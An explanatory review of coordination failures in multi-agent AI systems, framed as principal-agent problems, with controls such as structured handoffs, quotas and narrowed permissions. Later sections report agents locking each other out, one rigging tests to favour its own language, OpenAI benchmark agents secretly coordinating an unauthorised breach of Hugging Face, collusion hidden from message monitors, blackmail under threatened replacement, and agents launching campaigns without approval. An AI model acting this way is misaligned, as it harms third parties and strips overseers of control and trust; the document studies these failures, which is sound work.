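Each member's best choice of effort is 0.2. Output falls from 5 to 1, and the net gain from 2.5 to 0.9. Every member would be better off if they all worked harder, but none gains by doing so alone. With 50 members, each member's effort would fall to 0.02. *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts* (Rasmusen and Zenger, 1990) likewise finds that small teams can have more efficient contracts than large ones when the employer sees only their joint output.

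No other way of dividing the output solves the problem. Border explains in the lecture notes *Moral hazard in teams* that if only total output can be observed, pay can depend only on that total, and the shares have to add up to it. To make full effort worthwhile, each person would have to gain everything their own effort added, which is impossible when five people split the same output.

Under Holmstrom's solution, the principal might pay each member 1 if output reaches 5. If output falls short, the principal pays nobody and keeps whatever the team has produced. When the others work, a member who also works receives 1 for effort that costs 0.5, and one who slacks receives nothing. But when the others slack, no member can profitably reach the target alone, so a team in which nobody works is also stable. Rasmusen (1987) adds in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* that such schemes do not generally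 produce the best level of effort from people who dislike risk.

The principal could also measure what each member contributes and pay for that. Effort would return to 1, so in this example measurement is worth up to 1.6, the difference between 2.5 and 0.9.

### Which assumptions fit AI agents

An AI agent does not get tired or bored, so by default it has no reason to hold back effort, but its developer or owner can give it one. A developer might deduct points in training for long answers, or an owner might give each agent a limited allowance of computing time. If five agents each receive a fifth of the team's reward, but all of an agent's computing is deducted from its own share, they face the same choice as Holmstrom's workers. An agent that should read a whole contract may then score better by skimming it.

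This is easier to fix with software than with people, because wages have to be paid out of what the team produces and a training score does not. Groves observes that when compensation is only an indicator of success, the amounts need not add up to any particular fraction of output. A developer can therefore give each of the five agents the team's full score instead of a fifth of it, which returns each agent's best effort to 1. The owner would still need individual logs to find out which agent had done badly. The fix fails when the reward is real money, as when agents from five firms divide one commission.

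The assumption that agents have private information fits AI systems well. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* points out that a coordinating agent cannot see everything its sub-agents have read, partly because each works from its own limited context.

Language models may not mislead as skilfully as the sender in Sobel and Crawford's model, who always makes the most profitable claim that the receiver will believe. In the earlier rental negotiation, GPT-5.5 disclosed its user's budget, which that sender would not do. Current agents' reports may therefore reveal more to the other side than the table suggests. A retailer can't rely on this, since suppliers have good reason to train their agents to reveal less.

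The model also assumes that the receiver knows the bias, but the retailer may not know whether a supplier's agent is biased. Jiang describes work by Morgan and Stocken on investors who do not know whether a stock analyst is honest or wants to push the price up. Even a small chance of bias makes the analyst's reports less precise, but bad news can remain credible when good news does not, because a biased analyst has no reason to invent it. Similarly, the retailer can more easily believe a supplier's report of low demand than one of high demand. If the retailer can check only some reports, it should start with those that call for large orders.

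## Controls for agents that share one principal's objective

Suppose the retailer now scores all five agents on the company's profit, so none gains by misleading another. The agents can still misread each other's messages, pass on mistakes, agree on a wrong answer, exhaust a shared service or act without permission. The controls for these failures guard against error rather than bad motives, and the retailer can apply them all itself.

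Cemri and Pan (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined 1,642 records of agent teams working in seven software frameworks. They identified 14 kinds of failure from a close reading of 150 records. Annotators who applied this list agreed closely, with a kappa score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Faults in the system's design, such as agents repeating finished steps or losing the conversation history, accounted for 44.2 per cent of failures. Another 32.3 per cent arose between agents, which withheld information or guessed when they should have asked. The remaining 23.5 per cent were failures to check the result properly.

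According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), the systems behind this list shared a coordinator and a workspace. The figures are therefore good evidence about common-principal systems. But they are shares of total failures, so they don't show how often a team fails.

### Ambiguous messages

A *structured handoff* is a message between agents in a fixed format whose fields a program can check. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent as a sentence. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had to fill in a form, the fields for departure airport and cabin class would be empty, and the booking agent could stop and ask. An agent might still guess,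 so it is safer to have a program refuse any booking with an empty field. This delays the booking whenever someone has to answer a question.

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) compares simple and structured handoffs in teams of three agents. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor worked through the question with that answer in view, and a critic reviewed the result. Barrak filled these roles with GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro in eight combinations, and gave each team 127 programming questions, 283 logic questions and 263 standardised exam questions. With simple handoffs, each agent received the question and the current answer and replied with one letter. With structured handoffs, the system validated each agent's output and passed it on in a consistent format.

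The structured version was more accurate in 17 of the 24 comparisons, equally accurate in 2 and less accurate in 5. The largest gain was 36 percentage points and the largest loss was just over 2. The percentages of correct answers for some of the teams were:

| Test | Three Claude agents, simple | Three Claude agents, structured | Three Gemini agents, structured | Gemini alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
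| Programming | 61.4 | 97.6 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Exam questions | 89.0 | 89.7 | 93.5 | 92.4 |
| Logic | 79.6 | 79.5 | 85.2 | 84.5 |

The format may explain only part of the improvement, because the structured version also gave the agents clearer roles and showed the critic both earlier answers. The comparison cannot separate these effects. The structured teams cost about two to three times as much as a single model and took roughly eight to ten times as long, partly because they used three agents per question.

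A strict format can also cause failures. *MASLab* (2025) tested AgentVerse, a system that recruits agents for each task, on a fairly small 14-billion-parameter model. Depending on the test, between 22 and 57 per cent of the failures came from output in the wrong format. Stronger models probably make this mistake less often.

A message can have the right format and still be false. The forecasting agent's "105K", for example, would be a valid entry in a quantity field. Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, gave a model several reports, one of which had the right format but contradicted its source. Accuracy was 50 points higher when the system checked each report against its source than when it checked only the format. The retailer should likewise compare a forecast with the chart or sales data behind it, though this takes more work than checking that the field contains a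 number.

### Errors passed down a chain

In Barrak's teams, the planner's error rate was the best predictor of a wrong final answer. Executors and critics corrected the answer they received in only 1 to 10 per cent of cases, depending on the model and role. Reid and colleagues infer from this that later agents fix only a small fraction of earlier mistakes.

That reading is probably too pessimistic, because the percentages appear to count every question, including those the planner got right. On the exam questions, GPT-4o as planner answered 213 of 526 wrong, but the two teams it led finished with about 84 wrong answers. If both figures come from the same runs, later agents corrected at least 129 answers. The teams with Gemini as planner began with 58 wrong answers out of 789 and finished with 57. Later agents can therefore correct many of a weak planner's errors, but they barely reduced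 the number left by a strong one, perhaps because the other models found the same questions hard. It makes sense to put the most reliable model first.

Each agent in a chain may do its own step properly and still rely on an earlier step that was done badly. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a team whose later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier agents had found any substantial evidence.

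One control is to check the finished result against the whole of the original task. Cemri and Pan tried this on ChatDev, which imitates a software company with agents as chief executive, programmer and tester. ChatDev originally completed 25.0 per cent of a set of programming tasks. Clearer role descriptions raised this to 34.4 per cent, and a redesign that included a check against the whole task raised it to 40.6 per cent. These gains are worthwhile, but ChatDev still failed at most of the tasks. For the retailer, a whole-task check would test whether an order fits expected demand, warehouse space and available cash, even if each agent had approved its own part.

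Errors can also spread through shared files without agents messaging each other. Reid and colleagues recount a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. A Claude agent that was asked to look up the list created an empty file with its name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

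A note of who created the file, and from what source, would have made the mistake easier to spot. In the retailer's order record, each change could include the name of the agent that made it and a link to the document it was based on. The retailer could also save regular copies of the record and restore an earlier one to correct an error, but this would not recall an order that a supplier had already shipped.

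All these checks need a reliable standard. Barrak could trace each error to an agent because the tests came with correct answers. A working system has to rely on substitutes, such as software tests or past sales, which may also be wrong.

### False consensus and identical mistakes

Asking several agents the same question helps only if they make different mistakes. If five agents are each right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. If they always make the same errors, the majority is still right only 70 per cent of the time, so paying for the other four agents doesn't improve accuracy.

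Real models' errors are partly correlated. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, random wrong answers would match a third of the time. Copies of one model can be even more alike. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

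Using different models might reduce the errors that agents share, but the evidence is mixed. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) combined two small models whose errors overlapped less than those of copies of a single model, but the accuracy of their majority vote rose by only 0.3 points. In AI Village, the belief in the contact list spread even though the agents ran on a mixture of models. Using several models also means maintaining all of them, including some weaker than the best one available.

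Discussion can worsen the problem by drawing agents toward a shared error. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model, debate 250 academic questions over three rounds. The debates were about as accurate as a vote among separate answers that used a similar amount of compute. But the debating agents unanimously agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4 per cent of questions, compared with 2.4 per cent for five agents answering separately. An overseer should therefore trust unanimous agreement less when agents have discussed a question than when they have answered it separately.

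A simple model from the same paper shows when discussion helps. Let p be the share of agents that are right before a round of discussion, a the chance that a wrong agent becomes right, and b the chance that a right agent becomes wrong. The share that is right then changes by

(1 − p)a − pb

which is negative whenever p is greater than a/(a + b). If a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, the threshold is 0.75. A group that starts at 60 per cent gains 6 points from a round, while one that starts at 80 per cent loses 2. The model assumes that a and b do not depend on how many agents already agree, which is unrealistic for agents that follow the majority. Still, it explains why discussion may help a weak group and harm a strong one. It also shows the value of an outside test that rejects most wrong changes: the test lowers b, and so raises the threshold toward 1.

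Where no such test exists, Reid and colleagues recommend having agents answer before they see each other's answers and varying the order in which they speak. They also suggest assigning one agent to argue against the majority. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026), each agent gives a private answer as well as the one it publishes to the group. An overseer can use the same method to find agents that disagree but go along with the majority. This requires little more than some extra output, although an agent's private answer may not be its real best estimate.

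### Facts that only one agent holds

Independent answers are not enough when each agent has a different part of the evidence. Psychologists study this problem with *hidden-profile* tasks, in which the facts everyone shares favour a wrong choice and the facts held by individuals favour the right one. *Consilience* (2026) summarises research showing that human groups spend much more of their discussion on shared facts than on facts only one member knows.

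Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options in hiring, investment or property. Each model played 400 rounds. Groups running on Mythos 5 voted for the right option about 85 per cent of the time. Groups running on the other models did so between 17 and 36 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance, because the shared facts favoured the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

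Groups of people have the same trouble to a lesser degree. In the human trials in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), accuracy rose from 12.5 per cent before discussion to 38.5 per cent after it. People who had all the facts from the start scored 60.4 per cent. GPT-4.1 agents scored 0.8 per cent before discussion and 73.3 per cent with all the facts, so the decisions were not too hard for them.

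Agents fail partly because they often don't share everything they know. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's version of the task, all five agents disclosed all their private facts in only 6 per cent of cases. The remedy is to collect the agents' facts before they debate the answer.

Han tested a shared table of checked records on a puzzle with 12 possible answers and 16 clue cards, each of which ruled some answers out. Each agent copied its cards into records with fixed fields. The system checked every record against its card and merged the valid ones into one table, from which a final agent chose an answer. Accuracy was 26 per cent when three agents held two cards each, 96 per cent when they held four each, and 100 per cent when four agents covered all 16 cards. On this puzzle, an 8-billion-parameter model with the table beat a 70-billion-parameter model without it by 58 points.

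The method works best when the designer knows in advance what kinds of facts matter. This was easy in the puzzle because every card had the same format. The retailer could use a form to ask its agents for stock levels and delivery dates, but the form might have no field for news that a supplier's factory has flooded. An open question at the end, such as "What do you know that the others may not?", would cover some of these cases.

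### Overuse of shared resources

Agents can overload a shared service even if none of them wants to harm the others. In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, agents had no way to coordinate, so they set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. This resulted in 2.4 million requests for 117 accepted jobs. An agent scored on its owner's profit could make the same mistake if it did not know how many others were sending requests this often.

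The simplest control is a quota enforced by the system, which doesn't depend on the agents' instructions or willingness to cooperate. A limit of one request a minute would have cut each such program's traffic from 1,800 requests a minute to one. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on rules, but notes that this depends on their instructions and willingness to cooperate. Limits on spending and retries are also useful. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) mentions a catalogue of 63 incidents in working systems, including endless loops, repeated retries and exhausted budgets.

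Fixed quotas can waste capacity. If a retailer gives five agents 20 credits each, one may stall because it needs 30 while another leaves 15 unused. The retailer owns all the credits, so it can move unused ones to the most urgent order without compensating anyone.

Shared files need a similar control. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, agents merged a smaller share of their proposed code changes as the swarm grew from 10 agents to 80, and the drop was steepest for the older models. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 changes and Opus 4.6 opened 980, and both closed few of them. Assigning roles to teams or putting one agent in charge as chief executive made little difference. Cemri and Pan did improve ChatDev by making its agents' roles clearer, but ChatDev had far fewer agents to coordinate.

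Giving each file one owner prevents most of these clashes, and newer models largely did this unprompted, but it may leave nobody responsible for how the parts fit together. Every swarm produced a bad game, with a confusing interface and a speed that did not suit human players, although Anthropic attributes this partly to the models' poor taste.

### Sub-agents that exceed their authority

An agent that lacks permission to do something may ask another agent that has it. Security engineers call the second agent a *confused deputy* if it carries out the request without checking that the first was entitled to make it. For example, the retailer's pricing agent cannot place orders, so it might ask the purchasing agent to buy 500 units for a promotion. Reid and colleagues consider language models especially prone to comply, because their training rarely teaches them to question the authority of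 whoever gives an instruction.

The remedy is to pass on less authority at each step. Suppose the purchasing agent may spend $50,000 a week. A sub-agent that compares delivery quotes needs to read prices but not spend money. One that places a single order might be allowed to spend up to $4,000 with one approved supplier within one hour, so it can lose at most $4,000 if it misreads the order.

The system should check permission again when the sub-agent acts, since the retailer may have cancelled the promotion in the meantime. It should also trace the request back to someone with authority, because a message from another agent does not prove approval. Tracing requires each agent to have its own identity, so agents should not share a login.

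Sub-agents may also keep running after the agent that started them has stopped. Reid and colleagues recommend passing a shutdown down to every sub-agent, with time limits in case the signal fails. They also recommend limiting how many sub-agents can run at once.

Narrow permissions slow the work down. For example, a sub-agent that finds a better offer from an unapproved supplier has to ask for approval before it can buy. Permissions also don't prevent mistakes within the limits, such as spending $3,900 on the wrong product.

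### Payments, reputation and dispute procedures

The retailer usually doesn't need the mechanisms separate businesses use to deal with each other. In the earlier example of two self-driving cars, one car could pay the other to take the slower road. If one company owned both cars, it could tell each one which road to take. A payment between two of the retailer's agents would only move money from one of its accounts to another.

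A reputation record is useful to someone who cannot inspect the agent they are dealing with. The retailer can read its agents' logs, and it can test and replace the agents. It should still record each agent's errors, but only to decide how to assign work, because agents with nothing to gain from lying do not need the threat of a bad reputation to keep them honest.

Dispute procedures are for parties that have no common superior. If the purchasing and delivery agents disagree about which order should use the loading bay first, the retailer can set a rule, such as earliest due date first, and send exceptions to a manager. Reid and colleagues introduce reputation systems and dispute resolution only for systems that span several organisations. However, they allow that divisions of one business can count as separate organisations, so a large company whose divisions have their own budgets and targets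 may need some of these mechanisms internally.

These controls assume that the agents pursue the same outcome. Anthropic's three agents with incompatible instructions sabotaged each other even though they had one owner.

### When one agent or a fixed workflow is enough

Since every control has a cost, the retailer might ask whether it needs a team at all. A single agent sends no handoffs and cannot be outvoted. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) supports this with a result from information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything that one agent could read, and M the messages that a team passes on from C. Then

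I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

where I(Y; M) is the amount of information that M carries about Y. A summary cannot tell the next agent more about the answer than the full material would. The paper found that single agents matched or beat teams on questions with several steps of reasoning when both used the same amount of reasoning text. The inequality assumes that one agent can hold all the material and make the best use of it, and a real model may overlook a fact in a long document.

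Other comparisons mostly give similar results. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi collected 474 comparisons between teams and baselines that either took several independent answers or worked within the same limits as the team. The team was no better in 74 per cent of them and was 4.2 points less accurate on average. Six of the nine studies in the wider audit were designed to examine teams sceptically, so the sample may be biased against teams. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), teams made about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many errors as a single agent. Teams with a verification step contained errors better than teams whose agents worked independently. In Barrak's tests, three Gemini agents with structured handoffs scored at most about a point higher than Gemini alone.

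According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, communication can help when the agents hold different information, when an outside test can separate good answers from bad, or when different models make different mistakes. A team may also be worthwhile if the work divides easily into parts.

For example, Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instructions to search 15 open-source projects for software vulnerabilities, and provided a forum where they could share findings and review each other's work. A separate agent decided whether each reported vulnerability was real and new. When the agents ran on Mythos Preview, the team found 266 vulnerabilities, while independent agents that each searched an assigned part of the code found 21.

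The gap between the two methods is smaller than it looks, partly because the team processed 27 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, while the independent agents processed 6.5 million. The team still found more vulnerabilities per million tokens, about 10 compared with about 3. But roughly half of its finds were outside the core directories, which the independent agents had been told to search. Within those directories, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable for the number of tokens used.

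The team missed 9 of the 21 vulnerabilities that the independent agents found, so an organisation that wants to find as many as possible has reason to use both methods. The team's advantage seems to have come largely from its freedom to choose where to search, although its agents also built tools and specialised. The underlying model also mattered a great deal, since a team running on Opus 4.8 found only 41 vulnerabilities.

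Agents can spread exploits to one another through a shared forum. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes OpenAI agents that carried out an attack using exploits posted by other agents, so the owner of a forum should monitor what agents post there.

Reid and colleagues advise considering a fixed workflow before an autonomous agent when the steps of a task are known in advance. A fixed workflow removes improvised delegation and makes the use of shared services easier to predict. Errors can still pass from one step to the next, as they did in Barrak's teams, which worked in a fixed order. The retailer could reasonably turn its daily demand forecast into a workflow, but it would still need to check the result before ordering.

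Replacing all five agents with one would remove the handoffs, but that agent would need permission to forecast, buy, set prices and book deliveries. If it misread a demand figure, it could act on the mistake at every stage. The retailer would still need spending limits and a check on large orders, both enforced outside the agent.

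## When agents of one principal work against each other or against it

The controls described so far for a cooperative team are based on the assumption that agents with the same owner pursue the same outcome. This assumption failed in opposite ways in two cases from 2026. In an Anthropic experiment, copies of one model fought each other over a shared program. At OpenAI, agents cooperated closely on an attack their owner had not authorised.

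### One program, three languages

Anthropic based its experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. It told three copies of one Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, to rewrite the same Python program, which ran on a fourth machine. Each copy had to use a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript, and none knew at first that the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic did 120 runs for each model.

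Copies of every model soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work. Anthropic classed a run as ending by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. Some runs never reached any of these outcomes.

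With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never ended. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually settled within two hours.

The 98 per cent figure is less reassuring than it looks. In some of the Mythos runs that ended in a truce, one agent had first locked the others out and only later restored their access. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which version of the program performed best. The Rust agent looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the other two conceded and abandoned their instructions. The owner got a single working program, but the agents had chosen its language, and an owner whose engineers knew only Go would have had good reason to object. In the better truces, the agents removed their hostile code, explained the clash and asked a person to decide.

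These agents fought while following contradictory instructions from whoever wrote them, and none needed a goal of its own to do so. Using identical models did not help. The experiment covers one kind of task, with agents that could lock each other out, so the percentages are not estimates of how often ordinary teams fight.

### Hidden information and goals nobody assigned

Agents might also pursue aims that nobody gave them. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that designers should plan for this. They assume that a sub-agent knows things that the person or agent above it does not, and that its goals may differ from those of its superior. If both are true, the sub-agent can gain by withholding or distorting what it knows, and the superior gets a worse result than it wanted. Economists call this shortfall *agency loss*.

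Rauba and colleagues argue that the first premise holds even if an owner logs everything its agents do, because somebody still has to read the logs. If reading them takes longer than doing the task, there is little point in delegating it. A coordinating agent faces the same difficulty because its context is limited. A model's written reasoning may also differ from the computation that produced its answer.

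The second premise is harder to establish. The paper relies largely on simulated scenarios in which models faced replacement or a clash between goals, and some responded with blackmail or leaks. These scenarios show that such behaviour is possible, but their designers built in the conflict, so they are weak evidence of how often conflict arises in a team doing routine work.

Rauba and colleagues divide the problem into two categories from economics. *Moral hazard* is hidden action, such as an agent secretly working on something other than its task. *Adverse selection* is hidden information about an agent's type, as when an agent behaves well in tests to gain trust that it later abuses. Monitoring agents and rewarding results can reduce moral hazard. Adverse selection requires screening, or tests that separate reliable agents from those that only appear reliable.

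They illustrate moral hazard with a gold mine whose owner cannot see how hard a worker tries. A good find is worth $2,000 and a poor one $500. Hard work raises the chance of a good find from one third to two thirds. If pay does not depend on the result, the worker has no reason to try, and the owner can expect

⅓ × $2,000 + ⅔ × $500 = $1,000

before wages, which the example sets at zero. A $100 bonus for a good find is enough to make hard work worthwhile for this worker, so the owner's expected profit rises to

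⅔ × ($2,000 − $100) + ⅓ × $500 ≈ $1,433.

The bonus works because the owner knows that the worker wants money. We know much less about what a deployed AI agent wants, or whether the promise of a better score would affect it. Rauba and colleagues argue that the assumption of rational self-interest fits AI agents better than people, because developers train agents to optimise an objective. This seems only partly right, because an agent may keep the habits it learned in training even when they no longer bring it any reward.

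Another view is that agent teams fail mostly through error, so owners should spend their money on better engineering. The records that Cemri and Pan collected support this, since system design faults were the largest category. Another of their categories, "inter-agent misalignment", refers to failures such as not asking for clarification, not to rival goals.

Those records cannot distinguish error from deceit, because an omitted fact looks the same whether an agent forgot it or hid it. The agents also had little to gain from deceit in the tasks they were doing. Errors probably account for most failures when agents have no reason to work against each other, but the counts are weak evidence of what happens when they do.

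An overseer can sometimes tell whether an agent is misreading data or responding to its incentives by checking whether its mistakes mostly go in one direction. If the retailer's warehouse agent overstates its free space as often as it understates it, it is probably misreading the data. If it nearly always understates the space, it may be responding to a score that rewards free space. The retailer could change the score and see whether the pattern changes, which takes less work than designing an incentive scheme for a problem that may not exist.

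### Measuring departures from a common objective

*Colosseum* looks for collusion in tasks where agents have an explicit common objective. The agents schedule meetings, divide software jobs or move patients and resources between hospitals. They talk, then act, and a formula scores their combined choices. The formula also assigns part of the total to each agent, so an auditor can calculate what would have happened if one agent had chosen differently.

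An agent's *regret* is the most it could have added to its own credited score by changing only its own action. *Coalition advantage* is the average regret of agents outside a suspected group minus the average regret of those inside it. Suppose the retailer's purchasing and pricing agents have a private channel and each has a regret of 2 points, while the warehouse and delivery agents each have a regret of 6. The coalition advantage is 6 − 2 = 4, which means the agents with the channel came closer to the best they could have done.

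Even without colluding, the two agents may have a high advantage because their jobs were easier, so *Colosseum* compares each result with a version in which all the agents talk in public. A separate model, GPT-5.4, also reads the messages and rates them for collusion from 0 to 5.

The main experiment tested 19 models in a setup where two agents had a secret channel. The agents had only their normal cooperative instructions in one condition, and in the other they were also told to maximise their joint reward.

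| Change after adding a secret channel | Normal instructions | Instructions to favour each other |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| Collusion rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

The first column gives only modest support for the paper's conclusion that most models tend to collude without prompting. If the channel had no effect and each model's advantage was equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more of the 19 would rise about a third of the time. The evidence for prompted collusion is much firmer, because the same calculation gives about a 1 per cent chance of 15 or more rising. The channel also gave the two agents extra room to coordinate, so *Colosseum* cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of more communication. In one unprompted exchange, an agent claimed a task and suggested avoiding duplicate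 work, which an owner might welcome.

The more useful finding for overseers is that agents' messages can differ from their actions. Some agents agreed to collude but chose ordinary actions, which the paper calls "collusion on paper". Others gained an advantage though the judge found nothing suspicious in their messages. A monitor that read only the messages would raise a false alarm about the first group and miss the second.

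An agent's position also mattered. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared resources usually achieved the goals they were given. When these coalitions set out to do damage, they raised the normalised loss for the whole system to between 0.16 and 0.30. When they only favoured themselves, the loss stayed between 0.04 and 0.09, about the same as with no collusion, so an owner watching total performance would not have noticed the collusion. Coalitions of ordinary departments had fewer options and were less effective.

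*Colosseum* found that auditing the secret channel and checking agents' claims each reduced collusion significantly. But its audits assume that the overseer already knows which agents might be colluding, which a real company would first have to find out. The tasks also involve only a single round of decisions.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents instead turned a shared software store into a message board, gained access to the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was the only principal, and nobody there had asked the agents to do this.

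Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They counted about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

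Both accounts trace the behaviour to tasks that the agents could not complete as intended. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, or 22 per cent, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents soon found a way to get the required answers by cheating, but they believed the scoring system would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about that system. OpenAI's version of it had no such check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' results.

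The agents organised themselves much like an effective team. They divided up the work, and one agent became a leading coordinator. Of 30 agents the investigators randomly sampled, 9 had received assignments that led back to that coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own task to collect information for the others. A model in which every agent simply maximises its own score does not explain this well. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined partly because they expected the shared research to be useful, and partly from a general inclination to help their peers.

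Most of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI describes one agent that paused because it had no permission to harm a real company. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop a transfer of private data. But more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active in the main phase of the attack quickly joined it.

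The independent investigation supports OpenAI's account of what the agents did and why. However, almost all its data came from 7 to 13 July, and it did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so OpenAI's explanations of both rest on the company's own analysis. The investigators took no payment and spent six days on site. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

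People had several chances to intervene earlier. An internal team noticed agents using a message board in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert about an agent on 27 June, but staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the software store after an outage, which happened to erase the board. The staff leading that response did not know how significant the board was, and agents had created a new one by 8 July.

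OpenAI ran the test under unusual conditions, with reduced safeguards and without the monitors that normally read its models' reasoning. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. In a later test, the instructions and software that surround its public products cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. An ordinary deployment is therefore probably much safer than this test. But having the same owner did not stop the agents from working against it, and their ability to cooperate made the damage worse.

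### Agents that would each wait for approval

A group of agents can behave worse than its members would alone. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) gave consultancy and software tasks to single agents and to simulated organisations of agents. The organisations did better on business goals but worse on ethics, even when each member was set up to behave ethically. Single agents refused more requests, but refusals explained only part of the difference. In an organisation, one agent makes a proposal and specialists then improve it, so a doubtful plan may gain support before any agent considers whether to drop it.

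The same can happen with an agent's willingness to accept human correction, which researchers call *corrigibility*. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) describes a company with two advertising agents and one marketing manager. Each agent can launch its campaign without permission, wait for the manager to decide, or scrap the campaign. The agents and the company have the same goal because they all receive the same payoff. The agents differ only in that each expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 if run alone and the other's to lose 0.48.

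The manager knows the true profits but sometimes makes mistakes. The chance that the manager approves a single campaign with profit u is

e^(u/β) / (1 + e^(u/β))

where a larger β means a less reliable manager. If β is 1, the manager approves a campaign that would earn 1 about 73 per cent of the time, and one that would lose 1 about 27 per cent of the time.

Waiting lets the manager block a bad campaign but risks losing a good one. If an agent's estimate has mean μ and standard deviation σ, it prefers to wait when

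|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

Here σ and β are both 1, so the limit is 0.5. Each agent's estimate of 0.48 is just below this, and either agent would wait if it were alone.

If both campaigns run, they share one budget, with 40 per cent going to the first and 60 per cent to the second. The agents then expect these payoffs, with agent 1's first:

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
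| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 scraps its campaign, agent 1 waits, because waiting gives it 0.49 rather than 0.48. If agent 2 waits, agent 1 expects 0.41 from launching and 0.39 from waiting, so it launches. Agent 2 then does better by launching too, because launching gives it 0.10 rather than 0.03. Both campaigns go ahead without approval, and this is the only combination of choices in which neither agent would gain by changing its own choice.

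Agent 1 launches because it fears that the manager might run only campaign 2, which it expects to lose money. Once campaign 2 is running, launching campaign 1 changes the company's profit by

(0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂) − u₂ = 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂

Agent 1 expects this to be 0.384, with a variance of 0.32. The same rule now sets a limit of 0.16, so the agent no longer has an incentive to wait.

If total profit were the sum of each campaign's separate profit, launching campaign 1 would always add u₁, whatever the other agent did. Agrawal and colleagues prove that, in this case, any number of agents that would each wait alone also wait as a group. The retailer's orders for unrelated products with separate budgets nearly meet this condition. Two bulk orders that need the same limited warehouse space do not, so the retailer should test the agents placing those orders as a group.

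The model's agents are not language models, and they cannot communicate or revise their decisions. The example also depends on small margins, although the paper reports the same effect for many other ways of combining payoffs. If the manager never made mistakes, neither agent would do worse by waiting, so more reliable approval decisions should help. The most direct remedy is a control outside the agents that prevents them from launching anything without approval, so that they no longer have the choice the result describes.

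### What agents learn from working together

Some of these failures may begin in training. In its review of recent incidents, the Cooperative AI Foundation argues that training for teamwork, for individual credit and for competition could each produce a different failure. The evidence for these predictions is uneven.

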